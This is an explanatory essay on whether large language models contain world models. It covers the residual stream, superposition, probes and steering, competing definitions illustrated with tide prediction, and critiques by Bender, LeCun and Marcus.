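# Do language models contain a world model? What sparse autoencoders show about their internal concepts

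## How a language model works and what can be read inside it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeating that step. Researchers disagree about what the program has learned that lets it do this. Some think that good enough prediction requires a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged or changes and that the system uses to predict or act. Others think that a language model has learned only which words tend to go with which. Researchers can now partly test these views by inspecting and altering the numbers inside the models.

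A short prompt brings out the issue:

> The keys are in the drawer. Ann moves them to the shelf. The keys are now on the

The right continuation is "shelf", and current models have no trouble finding it. How they find it is harder to say.

### From text to the next token

Language models work on *tokens*, the entries of a fixed vocabulary, each of which is a whole word or a fragment of one. The keys prompt is about twenty tokens long, counting the full stops. The model first replaces each token with a *vector*, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96). In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part gives each token's vector a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it,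 and the second part then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The layers multiply and add using billions of adjustable numbers, the *weights*, whose values come from training rather than from rules that someone wrote. Developers run the model over a corpus that often contains trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the next token were "shelf" and the model had given it a probability of 0.2, the error would be about 1.61; at 0.8 it would be about 0.22. Further training on sample conversations and human-ranked answers then turns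 a model that continues text into a chatbot.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The weights can store general knowledge, such as that keys are often in drawers or that moving an object changes where it is. But Ann is invented, so the weights can't store where her keys are, and any record the model has of them must be in the activations.

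### Word statistics or a record of the keys

Word statistics alone are more useful for completing this prompt than one might expect. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed the limiting case, a transformer with no layers. It cannot move information between tokens, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which. On the keys prompt, it would predict whatever most often follows "the" in English. Adding one attention layer lets the model also learn patterns that skip over words, so "keys" earlier in the prompt, together with the final "the", can raise the probability of "drawer" or "table".

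Simple rules do even better. A model could name the place mentioned last, or it could rely on the word "on", since things lie *on* shelves but *in* drawers. Either rule produces "shelf". Each is a *heuristic*, a local rule that gives the right output in familiar cases without representing the underlying situation. The correct answer to this one prompt is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents the situation.

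Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used a harder test. They generated short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves objects between a box, a bag, a basket and a drawer. For example, a key goes from the basket to the box, a photo then goes from the basket to the bag, and the question is where the key is. The last place mentioned is the wrong answer. The researchers also swapped the objects for made-up words ("kel" for "key") or for absurdities such as a volcano or silence, so that the models couldn't rely on associations such as keys being kept in drawers. The models assigned the made-up-word stories probabilities at least 10<sup>17</sup> times lower than the ordinary ones, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points. A small model with 410 million weights matched the human participants,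 who picked the right continuation 79% of the time. Two models with about 70 billion weights were close to perfect.

That makes simple association between objects and places a poor explanation, but it does not establish that the models keep a record of where things are. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that one cannot identify a model's method from its outputs. A model might be using more sophisticated heuristics.

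In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks whether language models succeed by approximately retrieving memorised text, by using many brittle heuristics, or by using something like the world models that people seem to have. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that a network trained to predict the next word "is learning a world model" because text is "a projection of the world". Other prominent researchers reject this. In a 2022 survey, specialists in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

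### The residual stream

Anyone who wants to look for a record of the keys needs to know where in the activations to look. At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth it is simply a sum:

residual stream = original token vector + everything the layers so far have added

The residual stream at each position has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer cancels it. Attention carries information from one position's stream to another's.

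At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than which token is at that position, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic. At the final layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next token.

The keys prompt contains the lower-case token "the" three times. All three start from the same token vector but must lead to different predictions. At the first, after "The keys are in", the model can only spread probability over words like "drawer", "car" and "kitchen". At the last, it should favour "shelf", and the information that makes the difference must have come through attention from earlier in the prompt. The stream at that last "the" is therefore an obvious place to look for that information.

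### Concepts as directions

The most influential proposal for how networks store concepts is the *linear representation hypothesis*, according to which they store them as directions in activation space. A *direction* is a line through that space, and how far an activation lies along it can encode how strongly something is represented. A concept probably doesn't correspond to a single entry in the vector.

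The idea is older than today's models. Researchers found in 2013 that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) show that the evidence was uneven even then. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. They also separate two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version, that *all* the concepts a network uses are directions, already has counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that *some* concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a stated model, place in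 the network, concept and dataset. That seems right, and it is a good reason to be suspicious of general claims about what language models represent.

There is also a reason to expect models to store concepts along directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and that the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in one step. It does this by taking the *dot product* of the activation with that direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

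A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. In the proposed solution, called *superposition*, the network stores more directions than the space has dimensions, so they overlap and interfere a little.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Put three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart:

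A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. We store concepts by multiplying each direction by the strength of its concept and adding the results. To read a concept back, we take the dot product of this sum with the concept's direction and replace any negative result with zero, an operation neural networks use routinely.

| Concepts present | Stored vector | Dot products with A, B, C | Read back |
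|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| A and B at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the reading is exact. With two it finds the right pair at half their strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the stored vector is the same as if nothing were there, so no method of reading, however clever, could recover them. In general, for directions of length 1,

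reading for A = strength of A + (strength of B × overlap of A and B) + (strength of C × overlap of A and C)

and the terms after the first are the interference.

The arrangement works well only when few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for text because most sentences have nothing to do with keys or any other given subject. Elhage and colleagues saw this effect when they trained small networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Large models have a further advantage because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and these interfere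 very little. The researchers said they did not know how much of this would carry over to real networks.

If it does carry over, a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated things, so we shouldn't expect to find concepts by reading one neuron at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from both hypotheses when they searched Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations.

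### Probes, interventions and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. In the keys example, they would collect the residual stream vector at the last "the" in thousands of similar stories, label each vector with the keys' true location, and train the probe to predict the label from the vector alone.

An *intervention* changes a model's activations while it runs to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, a researcher might copy in activations from a story in which the keys end up on a table, then check whether the model now writes "table".

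*Steering* means raising or lowering one direction to change what the model writes, usually by adding a multiple of that direction to the residual stream. It does not always work as intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several complications, including directions that drift between layers or languages.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used probes and interventions on texts similar to the keys prompt but more formulaic. Each text describes seven numbered boxes, then objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on computer code, probes at that final "the" predicted whether an object was in the named box with accuracy near 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. Probes for each object's location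 among all seven boxes had accuracy below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the information it needs once the question is clear, rather than keeping a running inventory.

The model seemed to mark a removed object as gone from every box, whichever box the text named. The researchers therefore predicted that an instruction to remove an object from the wrong box would cause errors, and it did. When the text placed the hat in Box 3 and then said "Remove the hat from Box 0", CodeLlama omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of cases. Erasing the mark from the activations made the model include the missing object again in about two thirds of these failures.

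If the keys prompt works the same way, the model computes "shelf" only at the end, from information stored at the earlier words, and has no updated entry for the keys after the second sentence. This is much more than word association but much less than an up-to-date record of where things are. Whether it counts as a world model depends on how one defines the term.

### The two claims

The first claim is that language models have no explicit world model, meaning none that can be identified as an internal component. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus contrasts language models with chess programs, which store the position of every piece and update it after every move. He calls language models "giant, opaque black boxes with no explicit models of the world at all". He is right about their design, since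 engineers don't build a table into a transformer to store facts such as the location of the keys. It is still an open question whether training produced an identifiable structure that does the same job, and only inspecting the models could settle it.

The second claim, that nobody can tell what is inside a language model, has support from people who build the systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that developers still admit this. Marcus conflates the two claims, since part of what he means by a black box is that one cannot point to an articulated model of any set of facts inside it. In their strongest forms, though, the claims conflict, because nobody could know that a world model is missing without being able to tell what is inside.

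## What would count as an explicit world model

To show that a language model has or lacks a world model, researchers must first decide what counts as one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) observes that the term "lacks a precise definition", and published definitions disagree even about simple cases. Tides are a convenient test case for these definitions because people have predicted tides in at least three very different ways.

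### Three ways to predict the tide

A printed table lists the time and height of every high tide at one harbour for one year, about 700 entries. A fisherman at the same harbour does without the table and relies on rules of thumb: high tide comes about fifty minutes later each day, and the biggest tides come soon after a full or new moon. The third method is a machine that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed in 1872. It treats the tide as a sum of ten regular oscillations:

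height at time t = average level + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + … + A₁₀ cos(ω₁₀t + φ₁₀)

Each tidal component has a speed ω, which comes from astronomy and is the same everywhere, and an amplitude A and phase φ, which differ from port to port. According to the Science Museum Group's *William Thomson's Tide Predicting Machine, 1872*, the machine has a shaft and crank for each component, which carry a pulley. Gears turn the shafts at speeds roughly proportional to those of the components, and the operator sets each crank for the port. A single wire runs over and under all the pulleys, adding up their motions to move a pen, as the American Mathematical Society's *Fourier Analysis of Ocean Tides III* explains for a later version. The 1872 machine could draw a year of tides in about four hours.

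An example with two components shows what the machine captures and the fisherman misses. In an invented harbour, the Moon's main component has a period of 12 hours 25 minutes and an amplitude of 2 metres, and the Sun's has a period of 12 hours and an amplitude of 0.7 metres. When the two peak together, high water is 2.7 metres above the average level. About a week later they oppose each other, and high water reaches only 1.3 metres. High water also comes later each day, by roughly 37 minutes around the biggest tides and nearly 80 around the smallest. The fisherman's fifty minutes is about right on average but wrong by up to half an hour on a given day.

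The table can be exactly as accurate as the machine. According to the American Mathematical Society, a larger machine of the same kind generated the official US tide tables until the mid-1960s. The machine and its table give the same answer for any date in the table, so nobody could tell them apart by checking those answers.

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik used Kelvin's machine to explain what he meant by a model, which was a physical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". The machine's pulleys and levers combine oscillations the way the tide does, though they look nothing like the sea. Craik suggested that brains contain "small-scale" models of this sort, which let an animal try out actions before taking them. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates.

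### Compressed, simulatable and causal

Mitchell's definition, the most demanding of the common ones, describes world models as compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work. They capture causal structure and can be used to make predictions.

The printed table is not an explicit world model, because it lists every tide separately and has nothing to run. The fisherman's rules are compressed and yield predictions, but they contain hardly any mechanism to run. Kelvin's machine needs only twenty numbers for each port, and turning its handle simulates the tides.

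It is less clear that the machine captures causes. Laplace had equations for how the gravity of the Moon and Sun moves the sea, but *The prediction of future from the past* (2012) explains that they were impractical for forecasting, partly because the conditions at the boundaries of the water are only partly known. Kelvin and George Darwin instead fitted the tide's components to past measurements. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Simulating the rise and fall of ocean tides*, this requires a year or more of recorded water levels at the port. If engineers then build a breakwater that changes the tide, the machine will keep drawing the old curve until somebody measures the tide again. So on a strict reading of Mitchell's definition, Craik's own example of a model isn't a world model.

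Mitchell also describes a ladder of models, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that treats having a world model as a matter of degree. At the bottom is a lookup table. Next is a map, which shows how things are arranged, and then an orrery, a clockwork solar system that also shows how they move. At the top is a simulator, which includes the forces and can show, for example, how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Kelvin's machine is a kind of orrery. Writing in 2025, Mitchell thought that language models' ability to follow who does what in a story might count as orrery-like, but knew of little evidence that they simulate causes and effects in detail.

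Her definition describes well what people hope AI systems will have. It is less useful for deciding whether a language model has only word statistics, because a system could have much more than word statistics and still not meet the definition.

### A state that researchers can read out

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set the bar much lower and state it mathematically. They describe a network as a chain. The world produces data, the network turns the data into an internal state, and the internal state produces the output. The network contains a world model if

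simple description of the world = simple read-out of the internal state

for all the situations in question, at least to a good approximation. In the keys example, the description is the keys' location, the internal state is the residual stream at some token, and the read-out could be a linear probe. Researchers must choose in advance which functions count as simple. Otherwise a sufficiently complicated probe could do all the work itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

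Many trivial cases meet that basic condition, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if an equally simple read-out can't recover the same information from the input. A linear read-out can already recover a rough picture of some geography and social structure from counts of which words appear near each other, so finding such a picture inside a network doesn't prove that the network constructed it.

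A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple read-out works on the output. The keys prompt is a poor test of this because its correct output, "shelf", is itself the location, so any network that answers correctly must represent the location by the end. The same problem applies to Tang and colleagues' successful probes, which concerned only the box that the text had just named. It would be much more interesting to find that the network represents the location of another object that the prompt never asks about.

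To be *causal*, the world model must also determine some aspect of the output. Li and colleagues' example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network generated negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. By this standard, a single number for the writer's mood is a small causal world model. Li and colleagues describe their criteria as relatively weak, and they do not require the network to simulate the results of actions. They also allow for *local* world models, which operate only in some contexts, and suspect that a general-purpose system will have nothing broader.

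Kelvin's machine meets most of the definition. Its internal state is the set of pulley positions, which show how far each tidal cycle has gone. Moving the lunar pulley shifts the pen by a predictable amount, and the pen's height alone doesn't reveal the ten pulley positions. Whether the model is "learned" is less clear. The angle of each shaft is the elapsed time multiplied by a constant, and the definition leaves researchers to decide whether that counts as a simple function. If it does, the date already contained the model.

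The printed table fails because it has no internal state between the date and the answer. Li and colleagues say the same of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves. The fisherman tracks the phase of the Moon, but he reads it directly from the sky, so it is part of his input.

### Same state, same continuations

Other researchers define a world model by behaviour, without examining the model's internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games. A generative model *recovers* such a world if, after every valid history, it can produce exactly the continuations that the true state allows. Histories that lead to the same state must therefore allow the same continuations, and histories that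 lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation.

Testing only next-step predictions can miss a model's failure to recover the world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board. But if each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Perfect next-step predictions in every state would guarantee that a model had recovered the world model, but nearly perfect ones guarantee very little. Because a failure may appear only many moves later, Vafa and colleagues designed tests that compare longer continuations. They applied these tests to several domains, including taxi routes in Manhattan.

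The same idea applies to the tide, although it has no finite list of states. A high tide of 2.4 metres at the invented harbour may come a few days before the biggest tides or a few days after. These are different states despite the equal heights, because the next tides will be higher in the first case and lower in the second. The pulleys in Kelvin's machine are in different positions in the two cases. If the operator turns the handle too far and winds it back to the right date, the pulleys return to the positions for that date and the machine draws the same future tides. The fisherman can tell the two cases apart by looking at the Moon, but he applies the same fifty-minute delay to states that need different delays.

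The definitions differ most clearly on perfect lookup tables. The printed table meets the behavioural criterion for every date it covers but fails the internal one. It has no entries after 31 December, which is why tests of behaviour are much more informative when they go beyond familiar cases.

The criterion can also be too strict. If the wire in Kelvin's machine slipped, the curve would be wrong even though the shafts still turned at the right speeds. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that a network can likewise have a faithful map and still navigate unreliably.

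In ordinary language, even deciding which histories lead to the same state is hard. "The keys are on the shelf" describes the same room as a longer story in which Ann moves the keys there from the drawer. But "Ann puts them back in the drawer" follows naturally only from the longer story, so a tester has to decide whether the state includes where the keys were before.

### A structure that the system uses

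Philosophers have worked on a similar problem for brains. In a rat's hippocampus, each *place cell* is most active when the animal is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) calls this match a *structural correspondence*. Such a correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. The two sets of relations can differ in kind, as when joint activity corresponds to nearness in space.

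But such correspondences are everywhere if one is free to choose what to pair with what. Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) argues that a correspondence can help determine what a system represents only if the system uses, or *exploits*, it. Williams divides this into two requirements.

*Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the relations in question. Neurons differ slightly in hue, and one could match their hues to almost anything, but presumably nothing in the brain responds to hue. *Success relevance* means that the system does better at its task because the match is good. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between these patterns, the match with the asteroids would not explain how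 the frog catches flies.

A language model's internal states for countries and cities may match the real relations between countries and their capitals. They may also match the statistics of how people write about those places, and the model may be using only the match with the writing. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Williams argues that whether success means being right about the world or about the text depends on what shaped the model's behaviour. Next-token training rewards probable text, while later training on human ratings can reward answers for being true.

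Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's performance depends on its activations matching real relations or word statistics. Researchers would adjust the activations to improve each match separately, then compare the effects on performance. Real relations and word statistics sometimes differ. For example, texts may well mention Australia alongside Sydney more often than alongside Canberra, its capital. The closest existing experiment that Williams discusses varied only the match with real geography.

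Kelvin's machine satisfies both requirements. Its shafts turn at speeds in nearly the same proportions as the speeds of the tidal components. The pen's motion depends on those speeds, and a wrong gear would spoil the predictions. The fisherman uses a cruder correspondence between the phase of the Moon and the size of the tide. The table has a little such structure, because its rows follow the order of the days and the reader relies on that order to find the right row, but it has nothing that corresponds to the Moon or the Sun.

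| Criterion | Printed table | Fisherman's rules | Kelvin's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, simulatable and causal | No | Compressed only | All but causal |
| Simple read-out of an internal state | No | No, the Moon's phase is in the input | Yes, though whether it is "learned" depends on what counts as simple |
| Same state, same continuations | Yes, within its year | No | Yes, until the harbour changes |
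| Structural correspondence that the system uses | Only the order of the days | Roughly | Yes |

A world model, broadly defined, is an internal structure that mirrors part of the world and that the system uses. This definition is closest to the last row. It requires more than a successful probe but less than a causal simulator. It also means we have to ask how much a world model covers, since a structure can mirror one relation and miss the rest.

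### Three meanings of "explicit"

People who ask whether a language model has an *explicit* world model may be asking about different things.

One kind of explicit world model is a module that engineers build in, such as the model of the game in the chess program that Alan Turing designed in the 1940s, which Marcus cites. Kelvin's machine is explicit in this sense too. A built-in module can still get its contents from training. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) divided an agent into a large network that learned to model its environment and a small one that learned to act using that model. They knew where the world model was because they had designed the agent that way. Even so, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that such a network doesn't necessarily contain a world model by their definition.

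A learned component that nobody designed can also count as an explicit world model if researchers can find it and show that the system uses it. Place cells are the biological counterpart, which neuroscientists found by recording from neurons in rats.

Finally, people call knowledge explicit when its owner can state it. A rat's map isn't explicit in this sense, because the rat can't describe it. A chatbot can write out the formula for the tide correctly, but it might still estimate tomorrow's high tide by adding fifty minutes to today's, as the fisherman does, instead of using the formula.

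Language models have no built-in module of this kind, and they can clearly state a great deal about the world, so the disagreement is about the learned component.

### Facts, heuristics, simulators and understanding

A world model differs from a store of facts, however large, because changing one part of the model changes everything that depends on it. Correcting the setting of the lunar pulley on a tide-predicting machine changes every tide the machine draws, while correcting a misprint in a tide table changes only that entry. Similarly, a system that has merely stored "the keys are on the shelf" can answer one question. If Ann carries the shelf and everything on it up to the attic, a system with a model of the situation should place the keys in the attic.

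Heuristics can be very accurate and still fail when an irrelevant detail changes. Mitchell describes a network that learned to treat rulers as a sign of skin cancer, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. Another system played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Large collections of heuristics are harder to recognise. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes them as rules of thumb that don't cohere into a whole and may contradict one another. A network can also combine a world model with heuristics, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many do. A mistake caused by a heuristic therefore doesn't show that a network has no world model.

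Some researchers call a whole language model a world model because of the task it performs. In *From Word to World* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues had language models predict the next state of text-based environments so that an AI agent could check an action before taking it. These checks improved GPT-4o's results on a simulated shopping site by 5.5%. This use of the term follows reinforcement learning, where a world model is any system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A good simulator might have a world model inside it, or it might work more like the tide table. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a related split in the literature between world models as tools for understanding the present situation and as tools for predicting what comes next.

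Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that having a world model doesn't amount to human-level understanding, though they do not argue that AI systems can't understand. They borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter about a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets it to test 641 and asks why a certain domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can answer only that none of its neighbours fell, but the better answer is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi argue that someone can similarly check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. In their example from Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

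Gupta and Pruthi argue that if any abstraction, even "641 is prime", can be a state of a world model, then the idea can explain away any failure and cannot be refuted. This is a fair warning about loose uses of the term, but it has less force against the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Those criteria require researchers to name the abstract state in advance, find a simple read-out for it and show that changing it changes the output, and any of these steps can fail. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) instead divides understanding into three tiers.

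### Four questions to ask of any candidate

Since the definitions disagree mainly about which conditions are necessary, it helps to check the conditions one at a time:

1. Is the structure present? There should be a simple read-out that works on the model's activations and does not work equally well on the input.
2. Does it match the relations in its domain? Separate facts about cities are not enough for a map, which must also get their relative positions right.
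3. Does the model use it? Changing the structure should change the output in the way that the match predicts.
4. Does it hold in unfamiliar conditions? Kelvin's machine works for years that nobody has yet seen, needs new settings for a new port, and fails without warning if the harbour changes.

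## The argument that text prediction yields no world model

Some critics think they can answer these questions without looking inside a model, because the way developers build and train language models already rules out an explicit world model. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict tokens.
2. The training text supplies linguistic form, such as marks on a page, without access to what the text is about.
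3. No part of the design stores a state of the world.
4. Therefore, the model has no explicit world model.

No single author makes the argument in exactly these steps, and the people whose premises it uses don't all deny the same thing. If "explicit" means built in by design, the conclusion follows from the third premise alone. If it means learned and found by inspection, the argument must also assume that training can't produce a structure that the designers didn't build in. Most of the dispute is about that assumption.

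### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known defence of the second premise is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

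The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are and can't offer anything useful. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

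They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and each pair in M links an expression to an intent, which lies outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. The octopus sees only expressions, and according to this argument, seeing more of them would not help it recover the intents.

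Bender and Koller's argument is about meaning, though, and they never mention explicit world models. They accept that a network's internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, and they call what the models learn a "reflection" of meaning. Their argument therefore allows for a learned internal structure, but they deny that such a structure would connect words to things.

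Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) went further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and called the model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine. This claim rules out both learned and built-in world models, at least as a basis for what the model writes. But their reason is again what the training data lacks, and they did not examine a model's activations to check.

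### What LeCun and Marcus find missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to what generative models are trained to predict. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Choe (2022), summarizing the paper, describes it as a non-generative design for predictive world models. A generative video model predicts the next frame pixel by pixel. A JEPA instead turns the present scene and the next one into vectors and learns to predict the second vector from the first, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Adding a proposed action to the input lets an agent compare possible actions before taking one.

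*From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper (Dubois, 2026), sums up LeCun's case against language models as the claim that they predict tokens rather than states of the world and so cannot plan. LeCun thinks they lack a component that engineers design to predict the effects of actions. He left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI, and in July 2026 he still considered language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In an April lecture, he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, 2026).

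Marcus comes closest to stating the third premise outright. He defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities, and he says an explicit one must be a data structure that one can point to, like the board in a chess program. Nobody can point to the place where a language model stores everything it knows about a person such as Mr Thompson.

He also makes the separate, empirical claim that training doesn't make up for the omission. His evidence is mostly behaviour. For example, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. He allows one possible exception, a network that seemed to track the board in Othello, and calls it the only solid result of its kind that he had seen by mid-2025. In December 2025 he told Marketplace (2025) why he thinks world models are key to artificial general intelligence.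 In his November 2026 essay *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he complains about unreliability and cost.

### What a training goal settles

Taken literally, the first premise is false of ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained further after they learn to predict text. Even for a model trained only on next-token prediction, the premise supports a much weaker conclusion than critics draw from it. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the inference from "training reduces prediction error" to "predicting tokens is all the model does." The inference fails because a training goal can shape a model without describing how the model meets that goal.

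Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer the charge that language models only memorise by citing a small experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues. Nanda's team trained a transformer on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a clock. At first the model memorised the answers, so it got every training example right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got new sums right too. By then it was placing numbers around a circle and adding them as rotations, and it later discarded the memorised answers. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 would be a turn of 270° and 5 a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

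The training goal never changed, and both methods gave the right answers on the training examples, so someone who knew only the goal and the data could not have told whether the network contained a list of answers or a circle.

Goldstein and Levinstein give several replies to the parrot argument, some better than others. They point out that people also learn from statistical patterns, which is true, but people see and handle things as well. They suggest that representing the world could help a model predict text, since knowing some physics helps in continuing a physics textbook. This explains why training might favour a world model, though a set of heuristics might predict the text with less computation. They also list abilities that nobody deliberately trained, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, but many mechanisms could produce that behaviour. The reply that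 directly addresses the conclusion is that researchers have found structured representations inside trained models, and its strength depends on how well those findings hold up.

### What text reveals about its source

Sutskever argues that language models learn a world model because text is a projection of the world. Bender and Koller also call language a projection, but of people's communicative intents, and conclude that recovering those intents from text alone is hopeless. They disagree with Sutskever about how much of the original a model can reconstruct from the projection.

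In some cases, predicting text well requires learning quite a lot about what produces it. Suppose that someone behind a screen has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. She picks her first coin at random, and after each toss she has a 10% chance of swapping coins. A predictor sees only the resulting string of H's and T's.

If the first toss is heads, the probability that she used the heads-heavy coin is 0.9. Allowing for a swap, the probability that she uses it for the next toss is

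0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the probability of another head is

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 ≈ 0.76

A second head raises that to about 0.80. The best prediction always depends on how likely she is to be holding a particular coin, although the string contains no mention of coins.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 study in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden processes of this general kind. Shai's team found information in the residual stream about how probable each hidden state was, arranged in the geometric pattern that the theory of optimal prediction implies. So a network can learn from text-like data about something it never observes.

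However, a machine that switches between two settings could produce the same string, and no number of H's and T's would tell the two sources apart. A predictor can learn that there are two lasting hidden conditions without learning that they are coins. English text offers far more to go on, but it leaves the same gap, which Bender and Koller illustrate by saying that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut. The octopus argument is therefore much stronger as an argument about what an internal structure refers to than as an argument that no such structure exists.

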